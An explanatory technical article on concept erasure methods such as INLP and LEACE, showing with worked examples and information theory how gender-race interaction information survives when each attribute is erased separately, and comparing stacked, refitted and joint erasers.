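# Information about combined gender and race groups that remains after each attribute is erased on its own

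## What is concept erasure, and why ask about combinations of gender and race?

Concept erasure is a family of machine learning techniques that edit a model's internal numbers so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Researchers use it for fairness, since a hiring tool cannot act on gender if its input contains no information about gender, and for interpretability, where they remove a concept and see which of the model's abilities get worse. A typical experiment erases a single attribute. But people have both a gender and a race, and erasing one and then the other may not erase the combination. For example, a classifier might still be able to identify Black women after both edits.

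### A biography as a vector

To process a text, a neural network first turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. This vector is the text's representation, or embedding.

Later work on erasure keeps returning to an example from *Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering twenty-eight occupations, of which professors were the largest group (118,400) and rappers the smallest (1,406). They removed each biography's first sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For an invented nurse, Nancy Lee, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and some years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. One version of the system represents each biography as the average of ready-made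 vectors for its words. A logistic regression then scores each occupation by multiplying each number in that average by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. A predictor that uses such a weighted sum is called linear.

This system's task is not to predict gender, but we can train a classifier in the same way to predict gender from the biographies' representations. If the classifier does better than a guess based only on the overall share of women, the representations carry information about gender. A classifier used this way is called a probe. Gender is a protected attribute here, which means a trait that law or policy bars from influencing a decision.

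Deleting the gendered words does not solve the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs" from every biography. For each occupation, they then measured the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in the occupation whom the classifier places correctly minus the same share for men. For the averaged word vectors, the correlation between this gap and the percentage of women in the occupation was 0.86 with the gendered words and still 0.71 without them. Such gaps make an existing imbalance worse. In a hypothetical group of 100 surgeons, 20 of them women, a classifier that recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men finds 12 women and 64 men, so women are 16% of the surgeons it finds.

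### Projecting an attribute out: INLP

Erasure edits the vector and leaves the text unchanged. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) calls the assumption behind it the linear bias subspace hypothesis and traces it to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). The hypothesis is that all the gender information in a set of representations lies in a linear subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin. If so, one can remove the part of each vector that lies in that subspace and keep the part at right angles to it.

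For a single direction w of length one, this projection turns x into x − (x·w)w. Take x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then x·w = 2, and the projected vector is (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is zero. This is true of every projected vector, so a classifier with weights w gives everybody the same score.

The hard part is finding the subspace. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions instead, with a method they named iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

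1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors to which w gives the score zero. In matrix form, multiply each vector by I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It usually still beats chance, because several different directions each capture part of the attribute.
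4. Project again, and continue until no new classifier does better than always guessing the majority. The combined projection is the eraser.

Each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so for a binary attribute n rounds remove at most n dimensions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tried the method on vectors for the 7,500 most male-leaning and the 7,500 most female-leaning words in a common vocabulary. A linear classifier distinguished the two sets with 100% accuracy at the start and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%, so people are evidently poor at guessing which directions encode gender.

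INLP may remove too much information. In the 2020 experiments on biographies encoded by the language model BERT, it used 300 successive classifiers, and accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues later proved that, for linear regression, INLP does not in general find the smallest set of directions needed to erase an attribute. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one projection is enough in practice, where by their count INLP needs ten to fifteen. They average the vectors of each group and project along the difference between the two averages. They explain that the direction found by a support vector machine, the classifier INLP mostly uses, depends only on the points at the edges of the two groups, while an average depends on every point.

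### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the group averages matter so much. Let x be a representation and z a label that is 1 for women and 0 for men. Write p for the share of women, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the average representations of women and men. Expanding the definition of covariance gives

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

As long as both groups exist, the covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two means coincide. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues is that both conditions are equivalent to a third, linear guardedness: no linear predictor of z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one picks. (A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. The convex ones include squared error and the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises.)

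If the group means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. A linear predictor's average score over the women is its score at their mean, μ₁. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex penalty over a group is at least the penalty at the group's average score. So the predictor can do no better than it would if every woman's vector were μ₁ and every man's were μ₀. If μ₁ and μ₀ are equal, it would then give everyone the same score. Conversely, suppose no linear predictor improves on a constant under cross-entropy loss. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that constant, which happens only if the group means are equal.

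Plenty of edits equalise the means; setting every vector to zero is one. Belrose and colleagues looked for the gentlest edit among affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Their answer is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, and it has the smallest mean squared change to the representations. In the notation of He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, with x for the representation, it reads

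r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ).

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- μ is the mean of all representations, and x − μ centres the vector on it.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Σ^(1/2) is its symmetric square root, and Σ^(+1/2) is the pseudoinverse of that root (the ordinary inverse, where one exists). Multiplying by Σ^(+1/2) "whitens" the data: it rescales them until they have the same variance in every direction.
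- P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of Σ^(+1/2) Cov(x, z), the part of the whitened space that covaries with the label. For a binary label this is a single line, or nothing at all if the covariance is already zero.
- Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and the subtraction removes the result from x.

With a binary label and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to something more transparent. Writing δ for μ₁ − μ₀, one gets

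r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Every vector moves parallel to the line that joins the two group means, and only the distance varies. Substituting either μ₁ or μ₀ for x gives μ, so the two groups have equal means after erasure, as the theorem requires.

A simple example shows what the whitening achieves. Suppose representations have two coordinates with variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and that women and men differ on average by one unit in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. An orthogonal projection sets the centred first coordinate to zero, so the mean squared change is 2. LEACE replaces it with the centred second coordinate, which is its best linear estimate from the coordinate with no gender difference, so the mean squared change is only 1. Both edits guard gender equally well, but LEACE changes the representations less.

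In experiments, LEACE removed only 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier more accurate than always guessing the most common tag. On the biographies, LEACE reduced gender probes to chance accuracy, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The two methods are still the usual linear baselines. For example, *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026), on making retrieval-based language systems forget concepts, compares against both.

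### What linear guardedness guarantees

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear predictors, compared with a constant guess under a convex loss, on the data used to fit the eraser. A logistic regression trained to its optimum on those data gives everyone an identical score. He and colleagues point out that this result holds by construction, so a custodian who runs such a probe and finds it at chance has learned nothing about new data. The formula uses means and covariances estimated from a sample, and in the next sample the group means will still differ slightly from each other after erasure.

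Even on the fitting data, a linear classifier can be more accurate than a constant guess without having a lower loss. Suppose a linear score takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four women and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four men. Both averages are zero, so the score satisfies linear guardedness, but the rule "positive means woman" is right for six of the eight people. Logistic regression would not find this rule because its loss penalizes the two large errors too heavily. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method, where a few outliers can pull a group's mean away from most of its members.

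The larger gap is that nonlinear predictors can still recover an erased attribute. After the 35 rounds of INLP that left a linear classifier at 49.3%, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the same word vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, stayed at chance. Linear layers can also combine into a nonlinear predictor. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gives a construction in which the representations are guarded, but the labels that a four-class classifier assigns to them are enough to recover the attribute. Some erasers target nonlinear predictors, including the density-matching method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), but Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can stop every such predictor and leave the rest of the information intact without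 detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

Another limit is that guardedness applies to a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues noted that gender can be unpredictable across all the biographies but still predictable among the nurses. To counter this, they trained the gender classifier in each round of their profession experiments on people from one randomly chosen profession. Standard LEACE doesn't do this, and a result from Belrose and colleagues is consistent with the concern. Their erasure cut the gap in true positive rates between women and men, averaged over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors. The gap is measured within each profession, and equal overall means for women and men don't constrain their means there. Similarly, gender could be unpredictable across a whole dataset but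 still predictable among Black people.

### Two single-axis checks and what they miss

Two separate checks can overlook a combined group, a problem long recognised in law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) criticised what she called the single-axis framework of American antidiscrimination law, which examines race and sex one at a time. Her first case is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court saw no sex discrimination, since the company had been hiring women (white women) for years before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race suit against the company. The court held that the plaintiffs could argue race or sex,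 "but not a combination of both".

Crenshaw argued that the combined harm is only sometimes of a separate kind. In her account, Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, and often as the two added together. But sometimes they experience it specifically as Black women, which she distinguished from "the sum of race and sex discrimination." She also acknowledged that other courts had accepted such claims.

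*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gave the statistical version. It uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a classifier that looks fair on each protected attribute but is badly unfair to a subgroup defined by a combination of them. In the paper's example, race and gender are independent, each splits the population in half, and the classifier gives a positive result only to Black men and white women.

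| Share receiving a "yes" | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares women with men finds 50% against 50%, and the comparison by race comes out the same. No Black woman receives a yes. The example is deliberately extreme, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data. Checking every subgroup becomes computationally hard when there are many attributes. With gender and race there are only four combinations, or cells, and nothing but habit stops an auditor from looking at all of them. (That there are four, and not more, is a simplification the datasets make: De-Arteaga and colleagues took a binary gender from pronouns, and the tweets in one of the INLP experiments have a binary "race" label that stands for dialect.)

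Kearns and colleagues were concerned with a classifier's decisions, and Crenshaw with harm to people. A representation that separates Black women from other groups harms nobody by itself, but it allows any model that uses it to treat them differently. Marginal erasure removes gender and race separately, without using their combinations, so it has the same structure as the two single-axis audits. Erasing gender gives women and men the same average representation, and erasing race does the same for Black and white people. Neither condition determines the average for Black women, so it is an open question what a probe trained on the four combinations of gender and race would find.

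## How can information about Black women survive when neither gender nor race can be predicted?

Each of the four combinations of gender and race has its own average representation. If the overall average is fixed, three of these four averages can vary freely. Erasing gender imposes one equation on them, and erasing race imposes another. This leaves one degree of freedom, so the four averages can still differ in a way that satisfies both equations.

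### The cell means as a sum of four parts

Let g be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let r be +1 for Black people and −1 for white people. Any four cell means then have exactly one expression of the form

mean(g, r) = m + g·a + r·b + g·r·c,

where m, a, b and c are vectors as long as the representation itself.

| Cell | g | r | g·r | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +1 | +1 | +1 | m + a + b + c |
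| White women | +1 | −1 | −1 | m + a − b − c |
| Black men | −1 | +1 | −1 | m − a + b − c |
| White men | −1 | −1 | +1 | m − a − b + c |

Solving for the parts shows what each one measures. The vector m is the plain average of the four cell means, a is half the gap between women and men when both races count equally, and b is half the gap between Black and white people when both genders count equally. The last part is

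c = ¼ [(Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men)],

with each cell's name standing for its mean. This is the interaction direction. It is zero when the step from white to Black is the same vector for women as for men, and then the position of Black women is just a gender effect plus a race effect. A nonzero c is a loose counterpart, for vectors, of what Crenshaw set apart from the sum of two single-axis harms.

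Now suppose that the four cells are equally large. Averaging over all women cancels b and c and leaves m + a. The average is m − a for men, m + b for Black people and m − b for white people. None of these averages contains the interaction direction c, so comparing the averages for women and men, or for Black people and white people, cannot reveal it, however large c is.

Erasure has the same blind spot. An affine eraser with matrix A turns a, b and c into Aa, Ab and Ac. *LEACE* proves that a representation linearly guards a label exactly when the covariance between them is zero, so A must map the original covariance to zero. With equal cells, the covariance with g is a and the covariance with r is b. Guarding both attributes therefore requires Aa = 0 and Ab = 0, but places no condition on Ac.

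A cruder eraser could also remove c, but LEACE makes the smallest change that erases the labels. When fitted to both labels together, on data whose covariance matrix is invertible, it sends only linear combinations of a and b to zero. So c disappears if it lies in the span of a and b. Otherwise some of it remains, and the means of Black women and white men lie at +Ac from the common centre, while those of white women and Black men lie at −Ac.

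The information that remains is an exclusive-or pattern across gender and race, rather than whatever is unique to Black women. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two variables is true. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses logic tables to show that the rules "both are true" and "at least one is true" contain this same pattern, although they look like different interactions. Each rule is the exclusive-or pattern plus separate effects of the two variables, and the two rules differ only in the sign of the pattern and the constant.

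Suppose some trait shifts the mean of Black women by a vector s and leaves the other cells alone. If the cells are equal in size, s contributes s/4 to each of a, b and c. If nothing else distinguishes the cells, all three vectors are parallel, and erasing gender alone removes the trait completely. If women and Black people also differ from everyone else in directions of their own, a and b generally no longer span s, and part of the shift survives. The surviving part follows the exclusive-or pattern, so after erasure Black women share with white men a trait that only Black women had before.

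### A worked example with three coordinates

This example uses invented data, and its figures are calculated rather than measured. There are four cells of equal size, and each person is represented by a vector of three numbers. The cell means are (2g, 2r, gr), and each person's vector is their cell's mean plus independent normal noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Black women are centred on (2, 2, 1), white women on (2, −2, −1), Black men on (−2, 2, −1) and white men on (−2, −2, 1). The parts are a = (2, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), so c is not a linear combination of a and b.

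The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect ranking. Before erasure, the linear score 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ distinguishes Black women from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.99.

The overall covariance matrix of these data is diagonal, with entries 5, 5 and 2, so whitening only rescales the axes. LEACE therefore sets the first two coordinates to zero for everybody and leaves the third unchanged, so a probe can use only the third.

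| What the probe predicts after erasure | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gender, among everyone | 0.50 |
| Race, among everyone | 0.50 |
| Race, among women | 0.92 |
| Gender, among Black people | 0.92 |
| Black woman against everyone else | 0.78 |

The third coordinate is centred on +1 for Black women and white men, and on −1 for white women and Black men. Each of these groups makes up half of its gender, so women and men have identical distributions, not just identical means, and even a nonlinear probe cannot predict gender in this example. The same argument applies to race.

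Among women alone, however, Black women are centred on +1 and white women on −1. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the AUROC is Φ(d/(σ√2)), where d is the distance between their means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution; He and colleagues use this formula in their proofs. Here d = 2 and σ = 1, so the AUROC is 0.92. Conditional leakage is information about one attribute that a probe can read among people who share the same value of the other attribute.

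When Black women are compared with everyone else, two thirds of the comparisons are with white women or Black men, and those have an AUROC of 0.92. The remaining third are with white men, whose third coordinate has exactly the same distribution as Black women's, so their AUROC is 0.50. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.78.

With the residue alone, however large the third coordinate, a person is just as likely to be a white man as a Black woman, so the probability of "Black woman" never exceeds one half. A yes-or-no classifier judged on accuracy therefore does best by answering no for everyone, which is right 75% of the time, and a probe judged that way would not detect the remaining information. A probe that instead names one of the four cells can detect it, because it is right for up to 42% of people, compared with 25% for guessing.

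The limit disappears once another source supplies one of the attributes. An employer who knows from an application form that somebody is a woman can predict her race from the erased vector almost as well as before erasure, when the AUROC for race among women was 0.999 because the second coordinate also helped. Interaction leakage is the information about combined gender and race groups that remains even though neither attribute can be predicted on its own.

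A decision rule built on the erased vectors can also treat the four race and gender groups very differently. A model that accepts everybody whose third coordinate is positive would accept 84% of Black women and white men and 16% of white women and Black men. Yet it would accept half of each gender and half of each race. This is a noisy version of the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues described. The rule is linear and uses representations from which LEACE has erased both attributes.

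Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, construct a similar case directly from decision probabilities. Two of their four equal-sized groups get a positive decision with probability 3/4 and the other two with probability 1/4. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' positive-decision rates. Unfairness is zero when groups are compared by either attribute alone and log 3, about 1.10, when they are compared by both. By this measure, the rule in the three-coordinate example has a combined unfairness of about 1.67.

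### Cells of different sizes

Real datasets rarely have cells of equal size, and when the sizes differ, the product g·r no longer measures only the interaction. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. In a population that is 80% white, r averages −0.6. The product g·r then correlates with g, so part of c enters the difference between women and men.

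A cell is one combination of gender and race, such as Black women, and its offset is its mean representation minus the overall mean. Linear guardedness of gender means that the women's mean equals the overall mean. The offsets of the two cells of women, weighted by each cell's share of the population, therefore add up to zero, and so do those of the two cells of men. Linear guardedness of race gives the same condition for the two cells of Black people and for the two cells of white people.

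Put the four products in a square table with genders as rows and races as columns. Every row and every column must add up to zero. If the entry for Black women is v, the entry for white women must be −v, the entry for Black men must be −v, and the entry for white men must be v again. Hence

share × offset = g·r·v, and offset = g·r·v / p.

Lengerich and colleagues arrive at the same requirement from statistics. They wanted a unique way to separate interactions from main effects in models that people try to interpret. In their canonical form, every row and column of an interaction table has a mean of zero, weighted by population shares. For two binary attributes, marginal erasure removes exactly the two main effects from the cell means, so only the pure interaction can remain in them.

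Under the formula, the product of a cell's size and its offset from the centre is the same for all four cells, up to sign, so a smaller cell must lie further from the centre. The figures below are again invented, for a population with one coordinate left after erasure and v = 0.04.

| Cell | Share | Offset | Share × offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| White women | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
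| Black men | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Black women | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The mean for women is zero, since 0.40 × (−0.10) + 0.08 × 0.50 = 0. The means for men, Black people and white people are also zero, so both gender and race are linearly guarded. But the mean for Black women, the smallest group, is five times as far from zero as the mean for white women or white men.

Black women and white men shared a mean in the balanced example. Here their means are still on the same side, but Black women are at 0.50 and white men at 0.10, so the residue partly sets Black women apart. With noise of variance 1, a linear score for gender or race over the whole population has an AUROC of 0.50 to two decimals, while one for Black women against everyone else has an AUROC of 0.65. Gender is much easier to predict among Black people (0.72) than among white people (0.56), although the eraser has equalised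 the overall means of women and men.

The displacement of a small cell has an upper limit, because v itself depends on the shares. Substituting the offsets into the formula for the interaction direction gives

v = Ac / (average of 1/p over the four cells).

In the table, the average of 1/p is about 6.46 and Ac is about 0.26. Dividing Ac by that average gives v = 0.04, as before. If the share of Black women shrinks towards zero while Ac stays the same, v also shrinks, their offset approaches 4Ac, and the other three cells move to the centre. When the cells are equal, every offset has length Ac, so a group's offset can be at most four times as long because the group is rare.

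The condition for c to survive also changes slightly. LEACE now removes the span of Cov(x, g) and Cov(x, r), which are no longer a and b but mixtures that include some of c. Part of the interaction direction c survives unless c lies in that span.

### What He and colleagues proved about erasing one attribute

He and colleagues have proved related results for a somewhat different situation, in which a hospital shares representations of X-ray images. The hospital erases a sensitive attribute, such as whether the patient has a chest tube, but keeps the information others need to predict a diagnosis. The theorems hold for any two binary labels, so gender can replace the sensitive attribute and race can replace the diagnosis.

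The theory rests on the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into a part within groups and a part between them:

Cov(x, gender) = q·k_B + (1 − q)·k_W + q(1 − q)(w_B − w_W)(μ_B − μ_W).

Gender is 1 for women and 0 for men, and q is the share of Black people. The vectors k_B and k_W are the covariances between representation and gender among Black people and among white people. The shares of women in the two groups are w_B and w_W, and the groups' mean representations are μ_B and μ_W. The last term comes from an association between the attributes. If women make up a larger share of Black people than of white people, a representation that shows race also gives some information about gender. Guessing one attribute from the other in this way, without using the representation, is called imputation.

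Erasing gender makes the left side zero, but the terms on the right may still be nonzero and cancel. Lemma 1 of He and colleagues gives the exact condition under which LEACE leaves gender information within racial groups. The eraser turns k_B into A·k_B and k_W into A·k_W. For a single binary label, A sends only the line through the origin and Cov(x, gender) to zero, so a within-race covariance vanishes only if it lies on that line. If k_B and k_W are nonzero and do not lie on the same line through the origin, at least one remains nonzero after erasure, and gender is still linearly predictable among Black people, white people or both.

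The lemma places no condition on how gender and race are associated, so it applies even when they are independent and imputation is impossible. In the three-coordinate example, the within-race covariances are proportional to a + c = (2, 0, 1) for Black people and a − c = (2, 0, −1) for white people. LEACE removes the direction of their average, (2, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). These cancel over the whole population but remain detectable within each race.

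When the attributes are associated, He and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the representation keeps a linear signal of race, gender cannot be linearly guarded both in the whole population and within each race. The last term of the identity is not zero when w_B ≠ w_W and μ_B ≠ μ_W, so the within-race terms have to offset it and cannot both be zero. Someone who erases only gender and wants to keep race readable cannot avoid this conflict by choosing a different linear eraser.

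Erasing both attributes makes conditional leakage avoidable. Once race is linearly guarded, μ_B equals μ_W, so the last term disappears whatever the association, leaving q·k_B = −(1 − q)·k_W. Both sides may be zero. If they are not, they equal the same v as before. In the population with unequal cells, the covariance among Black people is 0.20 and their share is 0.20, so v is 0.04. By the incompatibility theorem, conditional leakage is therefore unavoidable when only one of two associated attributes is erased and the other stays readable. When both are erased, leakage is possible but not inevitable, and whether it occurs depends on the interaction direction. He and colleagues also measured conditional leakage after LEACE, on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, but they erased only one attribute at a time.

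### The exclusive-or example in bits

All these results concern means, but even an eraser that also stops nonlinear probes may not close the gap, as a small example from He and colleagues shows. The representation is a single bit, the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. No classifier of any kind can predict the first coin from this bit alone better than chance, but anybody who also knows the second coin can work out the first with certainty.

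The coin example was made for one erased attribute, but it applies equally to two, because a bit that records whether two independent fair coins match doesn't help predict either coin on its own. If the coins stand for gender and race, both attributes are erased so completely that no predictor can do better than chance on either one. The bit still separates Black women and white men from white women and Black men. The third coordinate in the earlier example contains the same information with noise added.

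In information theory, this pattern is called synergy. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides the information that two variables give about a third into what only one of them gives, what both give redundantly, and what only their combination gives, which is the synergy. The paper's standard example is exclusive-or, where the two variables together determine the result even though neither alone gives any information about it.

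The amounts can be stated in bits. Mutual information, written I(X;G), is the average reduction in uncertainty about gender G that comes from seeing the representation X. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. I(X;R|G) is the corresponding reduction for race R when gender is already known. The chain rule of information theory then gives

I(X;G,R) = I(X;G) + I(X;R|G).

The left side is all the information the representation contains about a person's cell. A perfect eraser for gender makes the first term on the right zero. The second term can stay above zero even after a perfect eraser for race, because that eraser only makes I(X;R), the information about race when gender is unknown, zero.

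| | I(X;G) | I(X;R) | I(X;R given G) | I(X;G,R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-coordinate example after erasure | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the four combined gender and race groups are equally large, identifying a person's group takes two bits, so the exclusive-or bit provides half of that information. The noisy version provides about a quarter. The chain rule also holds with the attributes swapped, so I(X;G|R) equals I(X;R|G) whenever both single-attribute terms are zero. The leakage of race among people of known gender is then the same quantity as the leakage of gender among people of known race, and adding them would count the same information twice.

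In the three-coordinate example, I(X;G) and I(X;R) are zero after LEACE only because the noise is the same in every cell. In other cases, nonlinear information about each attribute on its own may remain alongside the interaction leakage.

### When nothing survives

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that equal treatment of all the combined groups guarantees equal treatment on each attribute, by the law of total probability. The same averaging works for representations. If the four combined groups have equal mean representations, so do women and men, and so do Black and white people. Equality on each attribute guarantees equality across the combined groups only under an extra condition, which depends on which classifiers the eraser is meant to stop.

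Against every possible classifier, the condition follows from rearranging the chain rule. If neither attribute can be predicted on its own, then

I(X;G,R) = I(G;R|X) − I(G;R).

The surviving information equals the average amount by which knowing the representation strengthens the association between gender and race. In the exclusive-or example, the two coins are independent, but once the bit is known, each coin determines the other, so the association increases by one bit. No information survives if and only if knowing the representation leaves the strength of the association unchanged on average.

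Molina and Loiseau show that if the attributes are independent, both overall and among people who receive the same prediction, the unfairness between combined groups is at most the sum of the unfairness on each attribute. So if there is no unfairness on either attribute, there is none between the combined groups. They add that these conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

Linear probes cannot predict the combined group if the four cell means coincide after erasure, which means Ac = 0. For a LEACE eraser fitted to both labels, this is true if and only if c lies in the span of Cov(x, g) and Cov(x, r), which is the span of a and b when the cells are equal in size. This condition holds when race shifts women and men by the same vector, so that c is zero, and also when the interaction only strengthens or weakens an existing difference. For example, with equal cells and means (2g + gr,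 2r), the gap between women and men is three times as large among Black people as among white people, but both gaps lie along the same axis, so erasing gender removes them completely.

Exact containment would be a coincidence in real representations. The image representations that He and colleagues studied have 768 coordinates, and the two covariances span at most a plane. An interaction direction estimated from a finite sample will almost never lie exactly in that plane, even if the true c is zero. The useful test therefore compares the length of Ac with the spread within the cells and with the length that sampling error alone would produce.

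## Does it matter whether the two attributes are erased separately, in sequence or together?

A developer can erase gender and race one at a time in two ways. In stacking, the developer fits a gender eraser and a race eraser on the same original representations, then applies one after the other. In refitting, the developer erases gender first, then fits a race eraser on the edited representations and applies it. In joint erasure, the developer instead fits a single edit to both labels at once.

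Stacking can leave race almost as readable as it was before erasure. Refitting and joint erasure both erase gender and race, and with LEACE they make the same edit. None of the three procedures specifically targets the interaction direction. These claims are derived algebraically from the theorems in *LEACE*, not from experiments, and they assume exact means and covariances and an invertible covariance matrix. The experiments mostly used other erasers, and their results are less clear-cut.

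### How far the gender and race directions overlap

Whether stacking works depends on the angle between the gender and race directions, which must be measured after whitening. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, the axes are at right angles, but the coordinates have a correlation of 0.71. Whitening, the rescaling step in LEACE, makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The dot product of two weight vectors then equals the covariance of the scores they produce, so a right angle means that the scores are uncorrelated.

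Let u and v be the unit vectors along the whitened covariances of the representation with gender and with race, and let ρ = u·v be the cosine of the angle between them. Up to scale, u and v are also the weights of the least-squares linear scores for gender and race, so ρ is the correlation between these two scores across people.

If both scores were perfect, ρ would equal the correlation between the gender and race labels, which is zero in a sample where gender and race are independent. Imperfect scores can also be correlated because the representation mixes the two attributes. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) reports that the biases for individual social categories intersect in word embeddings. This is a reason not to assume that ρ is zero, although it is not a measurement of ρ.

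### Stacking two erasers fitted on the original data

In whitened coordinates, LEACE is an ordinary orthogonal projection. The gender eraser removes the part of each vector along u, and the race eraser removes the part along v. Suppose that ρ = 0.3, and choose the axes so that u = (1, 0) and v = (0.30, 0.95). The covariance with race starts out pointing along v, and stacking changes it in two steps:

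1. The gender eraser sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns (0.30, 0.95) into (0, 0.95).
2. The race eraser subtracts the part along v, which leaves (−0.27, 0.09).

Race is not guarded, because this covariance has length 0.29. For other angles, the leftover fraction is |ρ|√(1 − ρ²). The race eraser still removes the direction v, but the first edit has changed the direction of the race signal to that of v − ρu. Gender stays erased because the gender eraser has already sent u to zero and a linear map always sends zero to zero, so only the attribute erased last leaks.

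The figure of 0.29 understates the leak. After the gender eraser, people differ only in the second coordinate. The race eraser then turns (0, t) into t·(−0.29, 0.09). This tilts the line on which everyone lies and shrinks it to 30% of its length, but keeps everyone in the same order, so a new classifier can separate them as well as before the race eraser by using larger weights.

The same happens in any number of dimensions. The race eraser can make two people's vectors identical only if they differ by a multiple of v, and when ρ is not zero, no two gender-erased vectors do. The second edit is therefore reversible, so any retrained reader, linear or not, can in principle recover everything that was there before it. The best linear reader's correlation with race falls to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value, which is 95% here, so a correlation of 0.60 would become 0.57. That loss comes entirely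 from the gender eraser.

| Edit, with ρ = 0.3 | Dimensions removed | Gender correlation left | Race correlation left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender eraser alone | 1 | 0% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Gender and race erasers, stacked | 1 | 0% | 95% | 1.91 |
| Gender erased, then race after refitting | 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Joint erasure | 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

The last column is in whitened units. Applying the two erasers in sequence changes the vectors almost as much as a proper erasure of both attributes, but the second eraser has no effect against a retrained classifier.

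An auditor could easily miss the remaining information. The best linear race score fitted before erasure gives everybody the same value after stacking, because the race eraser removes exactly the direction the score uses. A new classifier with a strong penalty on large weights may also fail, especially if ρ is small. With ρ = 0.01, the readable direction has only 1% of its former spread, and rounding or a little added noise could hide it. The auditor therefore has to rescale the edited vectors to equal variance and retrain the probe on them.

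*LEACE* describes how a similar failure could occur across the layers of a neural network. The paper notes that fitting an eraser for each layer on the unedited model and then applying them all together "may fail to fully erase the target concept", because each edit changes the input to later layers. Its procedure, concept scrubbing, therefore fits and applies the first layer's eraser, then fits the next layer's eraser on the edited model's activations, and continues in this way through the layers.

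### Refitting and joint erasure

Refitting is safe because a later affine edit cannot undo an earlier guarantee. If the covariance between the edited vector x and gender is zero, then for any matrix B and constant d,

Cov(Bx + d, gender) = B·Cov(x, gender) = 0.

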